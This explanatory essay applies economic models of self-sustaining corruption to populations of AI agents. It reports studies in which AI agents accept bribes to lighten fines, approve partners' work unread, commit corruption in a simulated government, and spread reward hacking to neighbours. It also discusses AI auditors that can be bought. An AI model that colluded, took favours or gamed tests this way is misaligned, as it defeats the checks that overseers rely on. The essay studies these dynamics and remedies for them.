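# Can populations of AI agents become stuck in corruption, and what gets them out?

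## What a high-corruption equilibrium is

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. A customs officer who lets contraband through for a fee is corrupt, and so is an inspector who signs off a friend's unsafe bridge. Corruption is rare in some places and routine in others, and it is hard to end where it is routine. Economists and political scientists often explain this by treating widespread corruption as an equilibrium, a state in which each person's best choice, given what everybody else does, is to carry on as before. In a high-corruption equilibrium, corruption is common and no member gains by becoming honest alone.

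The theory was developed to explain how officials and citizens behave, but it may also apply to AI systems, since governments and companies have begun to give them some authority. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) points to early uses in procurement, compliance and public administration, including Albania's appointment of an AI bot as a minister to tackle corruption. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) gives a reason to expect more of this. AI systems may deal with one another faster, and in greater numbers, than people can oversee, which is a motive for handing the oversight to other AI systems. It is an open question whether a population of AI systems could get stuck in corruption, as a police force can.

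Definitions of corruption differ mainly in whose power counts. The World Bank and the campaign group Transparency International define it as the abuse of public power for private benefit, according to Andvig, Fjeldstad and colleagues' survey *Corruption* (2001). Replacing "public" with "entrusted" widens the definition to cover abuses by a company's purchasing manager, or by a program that reviews other programs' work. "Corrupt" also does not mean the same as "illegal" or "immoral", as Bardhan (1997) notes in *Corruption and Development*. A lobbyist's gift to a politician can be corrupt but lawful, and some people would see nothing wrong in bribing a policeman not to torture a suspect.

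### Drivers and traffic police

Suppose a traffic officer stops a speeding driver, who offers $20 to avoid a ticket (the figures here are invented). The officer's superior learns of every such payment. An honest superior docks the officer $50, and a corrupt one ignores it. Superiors are promoted from the ranks, so the same share of superiors as officers are corrupt. The officer's expected penalty therefore falls as corruption spreads through the force. The last column gives the same calculation for a city where honest superiors dock only $15.

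| Corrupt share of the force | Expected penalty, if honest superiors dock $50 | Expected penalty, if honest superiors dock $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $15 |
| 30% | $35 | $10.50 |
| 60% | $20 | $6 |
| 90% | $5 | $1.50 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 |

Under the $50 rule, an officer in an honest force refuses a $20 bribe because taking it would lead to a $50 penalty. In a force that is 90% corrupt, the penalty averages only $5, so the officer takes the bribe. Economists call behaviour self-reinforcing when it pays better, or seems more acceptable, the more others do it. The tipping point here is 60% corrupt. Above that share, more officers join in until everyone is corrupt, and below it, bribery shrinks until nobody is. An officer accepts a bribe *b* when it exceeds the penalty *P* times the honest share of superiors, *b* > *P*(1 − *x*), so the tipping point is *x* = 1 − *b*/*P*, or 1 − 20/50. An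 entirely honest force and an entirely corrupt one are therefore both equilibria, even with the same pay, rules and kind of people.

Real officials also have other reasons to take bribes when their colleagues do. Bardhan notes that when corruption is common, a corrupt official is less likely to be caught, loses less reputation if caught, and can more easily find someone willing to pay. The belief that officials are corrupt can also encourage corruption, even when the belief is false. Bardhan recounts fieldwork by Philip Oldenburg on a programme that redrew farm plots in villages of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Oldenburg found very little corruption among the officials, but middlemen collected bribes that they said were for the official in charge and kept the money. Where everybody believes that officials act only when bribed, an honest official gets no credit for honesty and may as well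 start taking bribes.

Now suppose that for two years, honest superiors in the city with the $50 penalty dock corrupt officers only $15. A $20 bribe is then worth taking no matter what the other officers do, so the whole force turns corrupt. When the city restores the $50 penalty, the force stays corrupt because no honest superior is left to impose it. This dependence on past as well as present conditions is called hysteresis. The force is also an example of lock-in, because corruption has outlasted its original cause and a force with a different history would be honest under the same rules.

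### The facts that the idea was meant to explain

In *Leading bureaucracies to the tipping point*, Caulkins, Feichtinger and colleagues (2013) write that such models are appealing because corruption varies greatly between jurisdictions but tends to stay at the same level within each one.

Corruption can differ sharply even between neighbouring countries. Robert Rotberg, in the opening essay of Dædalus' *Anticorruption* (2018), writes that people in Botswana do not expect the police to extort money from them at roadblocks, while in Zimbabwe, until 2018, roadblocks were everywhere and people could get permits only by paying bribes. Chileans deal with their police and bureaucrats without petty bribery, which is not always the case in Argentina, Bolivia, Peru or Brazil.

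Bardhan thinks two older explanations handle such cases poorly. Liberal economists blame the regulatory state, which gives officials permits and licences to sell. This is largely right, but in the early 1980s Mexico seemed far more corrupt than South Korea or Taiwan, where the state intervened in the economy about as much. Sociologists tend to point to social norms, but saying that a country has more corruption because its norms favour corruption risks being circular. A model with two equilibria avoids this problem. In it, two countries with the same institutions and moral attitudes can end up with very different levels of corruption because they started on different sides of a tipping point.

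The model establishes only that this *can* happen. Botswana and Zimbabwe have different institutions. Rotberg describes the Zimbabwean police as woefully underpaid and gives much of the credit for Botswana's record to its first president, Seretse Khama. Low pay could explain the difference between the two countries without any appeal to history. It could also explain the persistence, since low pay may last for decades.

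### Two diagnoses

Economists usually explain corruption as a failure of supervision. A principal, such as the public or a minister, entrusts a task to an agent, such as a tax inspector, but cannot see everything the agent does. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent.) The usual remedies are therefore to watch the inspector more closely, punish violations more harshly, and pay a salary the inspector would not want to lose.

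Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2013), in *Why Anticorruption Reform Fails*, argued from interviews in Kenya and Uganda that this diagnosis is wrong where corruption is everywhere, because it assumes a principal whom nobody can corrupt. In a thoroughly corrupt country, supervisors share the incentives of the people they supervise, so reforms that rely on them fail. If a city buys cameras for every patrol car but the superior who reviews the film expects a cut of the bribes, the cameras make no difference. Persson and colleagues instead see corruption as a collective action problem, in which a group would do better if everyone changed but no member does better by changing alone. Klašnja, Little and Tucker (2016), in *Political Corruption Traps*, extend the analysis to voters and people deciding whether to enter politics. Each of these groups can help keep corruption going, so changing the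 expectations of only one is probably not enough.

The two views in this dispute are more compatible than they seem. Marquette and Peiffer summarise the collective action view as the claim that individuals gain little from resisting corruption when they cannot trust others to do the same. Supervision can still matter a good deal if that claim is true. In the traffic police example, supervisors impose the penalty, and whether it works depends on how many of them are corrupt. *Collective Action and Systemic Corruption* accordingly treats the two diagnoses as complementary.

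Corruption also sometimes persists because it solves people's problems. A driver who would wait a year for a licence through the proper channel has a reason to pay a bribe whether or not anyone else does. Persson, Rothstein and Teorell, replying to critics of their approach, grant that corruption may solve problems for individuals in the short term, but answer that it remains a problem for society as a whole, which supervision will not fix. That seems right but incomplete. If drivers pay bribes because of the year-long wait, the cure is a faster licensing office, and nobody needs to change their expectations of others first.

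### How an AI agent could be corrupt

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, that uses tools to pursue a goal. It may send messages, run code, search files or move money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats AI agents as a major focus of development, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

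Most AI agents own nothing, so "private gain" needs interpreting. It most naturally means whatever counts as success for the agent apart from its duty, such as points in a game, a finished task, saved computing time or a better training score. The agent does not have to feel greed. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru use a similarly broad list for agents that play officials, including contracts, preferential access, protection, status and staying in power.

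The plainest case is payment for leniency. Baltaji and Varshney had groups of five AI agents play a 15-round game. Each round, every agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew and was shared equally. The group earned the most when everyone contributed, but each agent earned more by keeping its points. One agent, the leader, could fine the others, and they could send the leader private payments with a note attached. The leader could take a payment and still fine the payer, so the experimenters could distinguish accepting a payment from returning a favour for it. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, set smaller fines for free riders who offered them bribes, even when told to put the group's earnings first. In groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, members seldom offered bribes.

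Corruption can happen without any payment. For example, two coding agents might have to approve each other's changes before release. Reading the code takes time, and a rejection delays the partner's task, so each approves whatever the other sends. Bardhan describes the human equivalent, in which a tax auditor overlooks evasion or an inspector relaxes a safety standard, and both sides benefit. Neither has reason to complain, so this type of corruption is hard to detect and therefore persistent.

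An agent can also misuse its assigned authority without a partner. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru gave AI agents the roles of a whole government, with a treasury, a parliament and courts, under three constitutional templates. A separate language model then searched the transcripts for 14 categories of corruption, from bribery and embezzlement to selective enforcement of rules. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed one of the core offences in none of ten runs under a template labelled socialist and in six of ten under one modelled on the US federal system. The sample is small and the models date from 2025. The count also records only whether corruption occurred at least once in a run, not how many agents were corrupt or whether one agent's corruption made corruption more attractive to the next.

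### Collusion and cheating

Much of the evidence on AI agents concerns two related kinds of misconduct, collusion and corruption. Collusion is cooperation between agents to break a rule or harm others, with or without an explicit agreement. Two shops' pricing programs that keep prices high together are colluding, but this isn't corruption because nobody entrusted either of them with power over the customers. A treasurer who embezzles alone is corrupt without colluding. The two overlap when an inspector makes a deal with the people being inspected.

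Reward hacking is when an AI system gets its reward without doing the intended work, like a student who passes a test by cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 12 networks of 256 AI agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test and could see the code of six neighbours. The experimenters planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

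The 44% figure is good evidence that misconduct can spread from agent to agent, at least on some tasks. In the traffic police story, though, bribery also grows because it disables the people who would punish it. The figure isn't evidence of that effect, because a faulty programming test doesn't become more faulty as more agents exploit it.

### A test for lock-in

Lock-in requires that two populations with the same present incentives but different histories behave differently, and that the difference lasts. "Incentives" here means the rules of the situation, such as the pay, the penalties and the means of detection. It doesn't include the payoff each member actually faces, because that depends on what the others do and so differs between an honest population and a corrupt one even under identical rules. A corrupt population that is slowly becoming honest has inertia, which is a less serious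 problem than lock-in.

A population that ends up corrupt from any starting point fails the test, because it has bad incentives but is not locked in. The last column of the table is an example, since a $20 bribe is larger than a $15 penalty in every row. The model of Caulkins and colleagues, in which a leader decides how corrupt to be and a bureaucracy follows, can produce either lock-in or bad incentives alone. For some values of the leader's gains and costs, a bureaucracy that starts fairly honest stays near honesty, while one that starts fairly corrupt goes to maximum corruption. When Caulkins and colleagues raised only the leader's direct profit from corruption, the system went to very high corruption from every starting point.

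The two conditions call for different remedies. A city with a $15 penalty has to change the rule, because even if it replaced its entire police force, the new one would soon become corrupt. A locked-in city already has rules that would be good enough elsewhere. A $25 penalty keeps an honest force honest, but if 90% of the force is corrupt, the penalty must exceed $200 before bribery starts to shrink. Some reformers conclude that only a large simultaneous reform, a "big push", can free such a city. Stephenson (2020) disputes this in *Corruption as a Self-Reinforcing Trap*.

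The test is unusually easy to run on AI agents because an experimenter can write their history. One population starts with a record of bribes taken and never punished, and another starts with a record of honest dealing. Both then play under the same rules. They must also run on the same model, because GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved differently in Baltaji and Varshney's game even with no difference in history. If both populations end up corrupt, the cause is the rules or the model. If the gap between them persists, the agents are locked in.

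## Formal models of why corruption sustains itself

The traffic officers had superiors to fear, but equals who police one another can fall into the same trap. Suppose that the AI agents in a large population check each other's work, and that any agent can waive a check in return for a favour worth 4 points. An agent loses 10 points if a colleague reports it. Only honest agents report, so the chance of a report is 60% when everyone else is honest and shrinks as corruption spreads. If *x* is the corrupt share, the chance is 0.6(1 − *x*), and an agent that waives a check can expect to gain

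4 − 10 × 0.6(1 − *x*) = 6*x* − 2 points.

On average, an agent gains by waiving a check when more than a third of the population is corrupt and loses when less than a third is. Honesty and corruption are both stable, because the first agent to waive a check in an honest population loses 2 points on average, and the first agent to turn honest in a corrupt population loses 4.

Raising the penalty to 15 points changes the expected gain to 9*x* − 5 and moves the tipping point from 1/3 to 5/9. An honest population is now much safer, because half its members could turn corrupt and corruption would still shrink. A fully corrupt population stays exactly as it was. Nobody in it reports, so nobody pays the penalty, and a penalty of a million points would fail in the same way. The higher penalty helps only if many agents turn honest together. In a corrupt population of 90, at least 61 would have to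 do so under the old penalty and 41 under the new one. (An outside audit would change the sum, because its chance of catching an agent does not fall as corruption spreads.)

### Why corruption may pay more as it spreads

The example depends on detection becoming less likely as corruption grows. In *How corruption may corrupt*, Andvig and Moene (1990) worked out what this implies for officials whose colleagues might report them to higher authorities. Lui (1986) had already made the same assumption in a model where young officials also consider the bribes they may collect when they are old.

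Even if colleagues never report each other, the chance of detection can fall as corruption spreads because, as Andvig and colleagues point out, investigators have limited capacity. An office that can examine 50 cases a year may catch most of 60 corrupt officials but will miss nearly all of 6,000. A monitor that can read only a limited number of AI agents' transcripts has the same problem. Andvig and colleagues add that officials may feel less guilt when corruption is common, though it is much less clear that this applies to AI agents. Bardhan noted that corruption also becomes more profitable as it spreads, since willing partners are easier to find.

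In Cadot's 1987 model, corruption can sustain itself even if detection does not become less likely. *A Formal Model of Corruption, Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the model as one in which an official who has stolen enough can bribe his way out of punishment. Suppose escape costs $1,000. An official who has stolen $300 cannot afford it, while one who has stolen $5,000 can pay and keep $4,000. Stealing a little may therefore be worse for the official than stealing nothing or stealing a lot. The key assumption is that the official's superior will accept a bribe that a successful thief can afford.

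In Mishra's 2006 work, agents lose more by staying honest as corruption spreads. An honest inspector among corrupt ones may miss promotions, or colleagues may hold up the inspector's own paperwork. In the example with 90 agents, an honest agent lost nothing beyond the missed favour. If corrupt colleagues also retaliate, so that an honest agent loses 3*x* points, then with the 10-point penalty corruption becomes the better choice once 6*x* − 2 exceeds −3*x*, which happens at 22% corrupt instead of 33%. The corrupt state also becomes harder to leave, because the first agent to turn honest gives up 7 points instead of 4.

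Voters who remove corrupt governments can still encourage corruption if they punish politicians for what their colleagues do. *The Persistence of Corruption and Slow Economic Growth* (Mauro, 2004) includes a model in which two politicians serve in the same government. If the first takes large bribes, the economy suffers, and voters, who may not know who is responsible, remove the whole government. The second politician, expecting to lose office soon, has little reason to protect future growth and takes as much as possible now. If the first had stayed clean, the second would have had a longer career to protect. An operator who shuts down a whole team of AI agents when any one of them misbehaves might create a similar incentive, if the agents' goals extend past the shutdown.

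Voters may also stop trying to remove corrupt politicians. In Klašnja, Little and Tucker's model, people who expect every candidate to be corrupt see no benefit in replacing a corrupt incumbent. Politics then attracts people who want bribes and deters those who don't, which confirms the voters' expectation.

Barfort and colleagues built a model of this kind of selection for tax collectors. Each collector deals with several taxpayers, who can pay the tax or offer a smaller bribe. Dishonest collectors accept bribes and honest ones refuse them, but taxpayers cannot tell which kind they face. Suppose the tax is $100 and the bribe is $40, so a successful bribe saves $60. If one collector in ten is dishonest, offering a bribe saves $6 on average. If half are dishonest, it saves $30. A taxpayer who needs an average saving of at least $20 to accept the discomfort or risk of offering a bribe will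 offer one only in the second case.

The taxpayers' choices then affect who wants to be a collector. Barfort and colleagues treat dishonest people as those who care more about money. The public sector pays less than the private sector, so dishonest people tend to work elsewhere when nobody offers bribes, but plentiful bribes attract them. The model has between one and three equilibria, and those with more corruption always have more dishonest collectors, even if the chance of detection is the same.

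Some evidence supports this mechanism. Barfort and colleagues, who considered the earlier explanations empirically unfounded, cite studies in which dishonest people were more likely to want public jobs in high-corruption countries and less likely in low-corruption ones. This pattern fits their model, but it could also arise if some other difference between the countries attracted dishonest people to government.

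Operators choose which AI agents to keep, so selection could favour corruption even though agents do not apply for jobs. If agents that trade favours finish more tasks, an operator who retires the slowest agents will unintentionally retire the honest ones. This selection would be strongest where many agents are already corrupt, because favours are easiest to get there.

Values can also pass from one generation to the next. *On the Cultural Transmission of Corruption* (Hauk and Sáez-Martí, 2001) describes a model that has two steady states with different levels of corruption. In the model, the effort parents put into their children's education determines which one society reaches.

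### Enforcers who can be bought

In most of the models so far, people work out which choice benefits them most. Evolutionary game theory requires less calculation. It assumes only that strategies with higher payoffs become more common, for example because others imitate them. In the usual equation, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. This may describe some AI systems well, such as those in which an operator copies the best-scoring agent's instructions to all the others, regardless of why that agent scored best.

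Many of these models start from the common-pool game that Baltaji and Varshney gave to AI agents. Punishing free riders can make contributing worthwhile. Researchers use the models to study what happens when free riders can pay the punishers.

*Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) models a population of contributors, free riders and enforcers. Enforcers contribute to the shared pool and also pay for a system that fines free riders. Free riders sometimes offer enforcers a bribe, and enforcers sometimes accept it instead of fining them. The table gives the results for five sets of values, all with groups of five. The first column is what a free rider loses on average to each enforcer, in fines and bribes combined. The second is what an enforcer collects on average from each free rider.

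| Free rider's expected loss | Enforcer's expected bribe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.64 | All three types coexist, with more enforcers than anything else |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Endless cycles of constant size |
| 0.42 | 0.32 | Cycles that grow until each type in turn nearly takes over |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | Everyone becomes a free rider |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | About 80% enforcers and 20% free riders, with no ordinary contributors |

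When most players contribute, free riding is profitable, so it spreads. When free riders are common, enforcers collect many bribes, so enforcers multiply. Once enforcers are common, few free riders are left to bribe them, and ordinary contributors do better than enforcers because they don't spend anything on enforcement. Contributors then become common again, free riding becomes profitable, and the cycle repeats.

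Bribes therefore help to sustain enforcement in this model, depending on how much the free rider gives up and how much the enforcer gains. In the first and last rows, the free rider gives up 0.1 and the enforcer gains 0.8. Under Liu and colleagues' conditions, stable coexistence is impossible without such a gap. If bribes are cash, the enforcer receives exactly what the free rider pays, so the only possible outcomes are cycles or a collapse into free riding. But approving a partner's work without reading it takes an AI agent almost no effort and may be worth a great deal to the partner. Agents that trade favours could therefore settle into the steady corruption of the last row, where every free rider offers a bribe and every enforcer takes it. The population reaches that state from any mixed starting point, so the corruption results from bad incentives rather than lock-in.

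Harsher punishment can make corruption worse. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) compares players who punish free riders directly with players who fund a central authority to do it. The authority also fines anyone who does not fund it, including the direct punishers. Without bribery, the players who fund the authority take over the population. The paper then adds players who contribute nothing and bribe the authority not to punish them.

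In a population of 100 with weak central fines, about 93% of players in the long run were direct punishers and 1% were bribers. With strong central fines, direct punishers fell to 10% and bribers rose to 19%, while 35% of players funded the authority and 20% stayed out of the game. Strong fines had removed most of the direct punishers, the only players bribers could not buy off.

Severe penalties did harm in this model because the authority fined honest people for enforcing the rules themselves. When Abdallah and colleagues added players who both funded the authority and punished free riders directly, the authority did not fine them, and they made up 96% of the population even under severe fines. A central monitor for AI agents could do similar harm if it penalised agents for reporting violations through other channels. The model does not produce lock-in, because players occasionally switch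 strategies at random, which makes the long-run share of each strategy the same from any starting point.

*Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (Liu and Chen, 2022) presents a model, based on a laboratory game, that can have two stable states. A randomly chosen member of each group becomes a leader who can use tax money to punish the others. If contributions to the pool are multiplied too little, everyone ends up free riding, and if they are multiplied enough, everyone contributes. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on where the population starts.

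If free riders are more likely than contributors to offer bribes, bribery lowers both thresholds and so makes full cooperation easier to reach. For one set of values that Liu and Chen use, contributions must be multiplied by 4.6 to guarantee cooperation without bribery, but only by 3.4 with it. Bribes act as an extra tax on free riders because, in this model, paying one does not reduce the fine or change the chance that the leader punishes. The model is therefore a poor guide to corruption in which an inspector waives a check.

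### When chance can undo a corrupt state

*Games of Corruption* (Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, 2014) models illegal logging. Two harvesters share a forest and can jointly hire an enforcer. An honest enforcer fines either of them for logging illegally, while a corrupt one takes a bribe instead. If legal logging costs a harvester *c*, the fine is *A* and the bribe is *B*, then logging legally costs less on average than paying the enforcer when the honest share of enforcers exceeds (*c* − *B*)/(*A* − *B*). With a cost of 4, a fine of 10 and a bribe of 2, more than a quarter of the enforcers would have to be honest.

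In one version of the model, 72 of 100 random starting points led to legal logging, and the other 28 led to a state where harvesters logged illegally and no longer hired enforcers. Corrupt enforcers earn more than honest ones while harvesters are paying bribes, but bribery ends in both outcomes because harvesters either log legally and have no reason to bribe, or have no enforcers to bribe. Honest and corrupt enforcers then earn the same, so honest enforcers survive.

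The two outcomes are therefore fragile. Lee and colleagues let harvesters and enforcers occasionally switch strategies at random, and found that for given switching rates, every starting point led to the same result. When enforcers switched between honesty and corruption equally often in both directions, about 45% of them ended up honest and nearly all harvesters logged legally. When honest enforcers turned corrupt six times as often as corrupt ones turned honest, only about 13% ended up honest and most harvesters logged illegally. The switching rates were tiny in both cases, but they mattered because nothing else favored either honesty or corruption among enforcers.

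A little random switching would not get the 90 AI agents that trade favours out of corruption. An agent that turns honest among corrupt colleagues loses 4 points, so it has a reason to switch back, and the population stays almost entirely corrupt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so AI agents will probably act honestly now and then. Whether that helps depends on how much an agent loses by being honest.

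Lee and colleagues also ran the logging model with harvesters who always recognised honest enforcers, sometimes recognised corrupt ones, and could refuse to hire them on that basis. This raised the number of starting points that led to legal logging from 72 to 95.

People may stop checking on enforcers when things go well, because checking usually takes money or effort. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models players who must hire an umpire before they trade, and who can pay to find out whether the umpire is honest. When umpires are honest, players who skip the check do best, and checking dies out. Corrupt umpires then spread, cheating follows, and cooperation breaks down. Players who check now do better because they refuse to deal with corrupt umpires, who lose their fees, and honesty becomes profitable again. Then the checking stops and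 the cycle restarts.

In a simulation with 50 players and 10 umpires, these swings continued indefinitely, and honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one over time. Larger populations, more random switching or more expensive checks could damp the swings, leaving a steady level of corruption. Recovery also requires checks to be fairly cheap compared with the umpires' fees and bribes. Recurring corruption is a different danger from lock-in, and perhaps a more likely one where operators can inspect AI agents at will, since a year of clean audits gives them an obvious reason to cut the audit budget.

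### What keeps corruption from growing

Corruption can also become less profitable as it spreads. Andvig and colleagues note that as more tax collectors become corrupt, they compete for the taxpayers who are willing to pay bribes, and the price of a favour falls. Similarly, each embezzler can take less when many others are taking from the same fund.

Competition may stop corruption from spreading without reducing it in a population that is already fully corrupt. Among the agents that trade favours, the expected penalty is 0.6 points when 90% are corrupt. If competition has cut the value of a favour from 4 points to 0.5 by then, an agent that waives a check expects to lose more than it gains, so corruption that started lower will stop growing before it reaches 90%. But if everyone is corrupt, no one is left to report it, and even a favour worth 0.4 points is worth taking. This population could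 have three stable states: honest, partly corrupt and fully corrupt.

Honest work may also become more valuable when few people do it. In another of Mauro's models, people divide their time between productive work and stealing from public spending. The more people steal, the more each thief keeps of what they steal. But wages rise as labour becomes scarce, so even in the corrupt equilibrium people spend part of their time working.

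### Do real populations have two equilibria?

In Mauro's theft model, too, the parameter values determine which steady states exist. People compare a wage proportional to *k*/*L* with a return to theft proportional to *a* + *b*(1 − *L*), where *L* is the share of time they spend working and *k* is higher when honest work pays better after tax. With the invented values *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8, the only steady state when *k* is 0.3 is one where nobody steals. If *k* is 0.2, there is a second, in which people work about 30% of the time and steal for the rest. If *k* is 0.05, the honest state disappears and people work only 6% of the time.

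The range of parameter values that allows both outcomes can be very narrow. In the model by Caulkins and colleagues, one parameter measures how much a leader can profit from the petty bribes that the bureaucracy collects. In one of their numerical examples, this parameter is 2.18, and whether the bureaucracy becomes honest or corrupt depends on its history. By their formula, corruption would die out from every starting point if the parameter were below 2.16 and everything else stayed the same. Nobody has measured the parameter for an actual government, so we cannot use the model to determine which case applies.

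Watching a population from outside also does not show which equilibria it has. A tipping point is unstable, so populations move away from it and observers seldom find one there. A country that has been corrupt for 30 years fits a model with two equilibria, but it also fits one where corruption is the only equilibrium, or one where honesty is the only equilibrium and the country is approaching it very slowly. Andvig and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the model is hard to test.

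Some explanations of persistence do not rely on two equilibria. Mauro describes Tirole's work on collective reputation, the trust people place in members of a group based on what other members have done. Members of a group with a bad reputation have less to gain from behaving well, so a temporary rise in corruption can outlast the generation that caused it. Mauro also cites Sah's models of crime, in which people learn mainly from members of their own group and the behaviour of past generations affects the present one.

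Officials are often more honest than the models predict, which is another reason for caution. Andvig and colleagues observe that in many developing countries, audits are so rare and penalties so small that almost any official should find corruption worthwhile, yet a surprising number remain honest. Something other than the expected penalty is holding them back. If this restraint does not weaken as corruption spreads, there may be no tipping point.

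With AI agents, an experimenter can measure how the corrupt share of a group affects a new agent's behavior, a relationship that the models assume. The experimenter would set the corrupt share at 10%, then 30%, and so on up to 100%, and record how often a new agent waives a check at each level. If that rate is below the corrupt share when the share is low and above it when the share is high, the group has a tipping point somewhere in between. If the rate rises a little with the corrupt share but never exceeds it, that would be evidence that corruption spreads between agents without trapping the group.

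## Formal models of how a population leaves corruption

The 90 agents that trade favours cannot leave corruption one at a time, because the first to turn honest gives up 4 points. Their operator could change this with an outside audit. Suppose the audit catches a waived check with probability *a*, however corrupt the population is, on top of the chance that a colleague reports it. An agent that waives a check can then expect to gain

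4 − 10[*a* + 0.6(1 − *x*)] points.

When everyone is corrupt, nobody reports, and an agent's gain from corruption is 4 − 10*a*, where *a* is the audit rate. Every agent therefore gains from corruption if the audit rate is below 0.4 and loses if it is above. An operator who raised the rate from 0 to 0.39 would see no drop in corruption, but raising it slightly further, past 0.4, would end it.

The operator can stop the audit once less than a third of the population is corrupt, because reports alone then deter the rest. Suppose a tenth of the agents reconsider their behaviour each round. After ten rounds of auditing, 35% of the population is still corrupt, and if the audit ends then, everyone drifts back to corruption. After eleven rounds the figure is 31%, and corruption dies out without further auditing.

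### Agents with different amounts to gain

So far every favour has been worth 4 points. In this version the gain varies between agents, spread evenly from 0 to 8, so the average is still 4. An agent waives a check if its own gain exceeds the expected penalty, 10*a* + 6(1 − *x*).

If the population is again fully corrupt and audits begin at a rate of 0.1, the expected penalty rises from 0 to 1 point. The one-eighth of agents with less than 1 point to gain from corruption then become honest. Their reports on colleagues add 0.75 points to the expected penalty, which leads another 9.4% of the population to become honest. Each wave is three-quarters the size of the one before, and the waves add up to 50% of the population. In general, at audit rate *a*, the honest share *h* settles where *h* = (10*a* + 6*h*)/8, so *h* = 5*a* and the corrupt share is 1 − 5*a*.

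| Audit rate | Identical gains: final corrupt share | Identical gains: honest share that would tip the population | Varied gains: final corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Above 0.4 | 0% | None needed | 0% |

When gains vary, small reforms work, and self-reinforcement multiplies their effect by four. The fall is 12.5 points after one round and eventually reaches 50, so measuring after one round would greatly understate the effect.

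However, the audit has to be permanent. In a fully honest population, reports alone impose an expected penalty of 6 points on an agent that waives checks, and a quarter of the agents would gain more than that by waiving them. If the audit stops, those agents go back to waiving checks, and as reports become rarer, the other agents do the same. Without an audit, this population ends up corrupt from any starting point, so the cause is bad incentives rather than lock-in.

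The outcome depends on how many others turn honest when one agent does. Each extra 1% of honest agents adds 0.06 points to the expected penalty. If gains from corruption range from 0 to 8, that increase turns another 0.75% of the population honest, and each wave of change is smaller than the last. If gains range only from 3 to 5, it turns another 3% honest, and each wave is larger than the last. In this second case, the population stays fully corrupt until the audit rate passes 0.3 and then becomes fully honest. AI agents that run on the same model and do similar work may well have similar amounts to gain, which would make their behaviour harder to change by small steps.

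### Does a trap call for a big push?

Rothstein (2011), in *Anti-corruption*, treats corruption as a collective action problem and concludes that, where it is systemic, small institutional devices are unlikely to start a process towards good government. Rothstein expects incremental policies based on better supervision to end in a "social trap" that makes the problem worse, and instead proposes a "big-bang" change, illustrated with nineteenth-century Sweden. Stephenson replies that corruption can be self-reinforcing without requiring a big push to end it, and that self-reinforcement may even strengthen the case for sustained reforms whose effects accumulate.

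Stephenson is right that the "big-bang" argument fails logically, and the agents with varied gains are a counterexample. Their corruption is self-reinforcing, yet a modest audit halves it, and most of that reduction comes from self-reinforcement. The agents with identical gains behave as Rothstein describes. A defender of the big bang could say that thoroughly corrupt countries resemble these agents, but that is an empirical claim that needs evidence beyond the observation that corruption is self-reinforcing.

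Even when agents have identical gains, reforms do not have to come all at once. If an operator raised the audit rate by 0.05 a year, nothing would change for eight years, and corruption would collapse in the ninth. Different measures can also work in combination. An audit rate of 0.25 fails when a favour is worth 4 points, and halving the value of a favour fails when there is no audit, but the two together succeed. They can be introduced in either order, as long as the first is still in force when the second begins.

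Small steps in such a population seem to achieve nothing for years, and an operator who judged each step by the corruption rate would cancel it. Progress shows up only in the third column of the table, which gives the number of agents that would have to turn honest together. That number falls from 61 of the 90 agents with no audit to 31 at an audit rate of 0.2.

Stephenson's 2019 working paper called it "mistaken" to argue for a big push on the grounds that corruption reinforces itself, but the published version adds that a big push might still be preferable for other reasons. One reason may be political. Corrupt countries are generally run by corrupt people, who have little interest in ending their own profits (Mungiu-Pippidi 2018), and a slow reform may give them time to defeat it. The worked example avoids this problem by assuming an auditor whom nobody can bribe. An operator of AI agents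 can often supply such an auditor, but not if the auditor is another AI agent that accepts favours.

### Distrust that outlives the guilty

An audit changes what an agent loses by being corrupt, but part of that loss may depend on whether others already trust the agent. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models what happens when people judge individuals partly by their group.

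Suppose clients hire contractors for either a valuable job, where cheating does great damage, or a minor one. Some contractors never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when it pays. Clients only sometimes hear that a contractor has cheated before, and they do not know how long the contractor has been in business. A contractor with no known offences may therefore be honest or an unexposed cheat, and the client has to guess which from how contractors in general behave.

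This can produce two equilibria. If opportunists are honest, clients trust anyone with a clean reputation, so a clean reputation is worth protecting. If opportunists cheat, clients offer everyone only minor jobs, so a contractor gains nothing by keeping a clean reputation.

An example with invented figures shows how a population moves from one equilibrium to the other. In it, 20% of contractors never cheat, 20% always cheat and 60% are opportunists. Clients hear of past cheating half the time, and they offer a valuable job only if they think the contractor is at least 70% likely to be honest. Newcomers replace a tenth of the contractors each year. A contractor with no known offences has an 88% chance of being honest in the honest equilibrium and a 31% chance in the corrupt one.

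Now suppose that for a single year cheating is so lucrative that every opportunist does it. Conditions return to normal the next year, but the opportunists who cheated keep cheating, because their records are already bad and further cheating hardly worsens them. Newcomers have clean records, but clients cannot tell them from older contractors whose offences never became known. Even if every newcomer stayed honest, clients would not reach 70% confidence until the ninth year.

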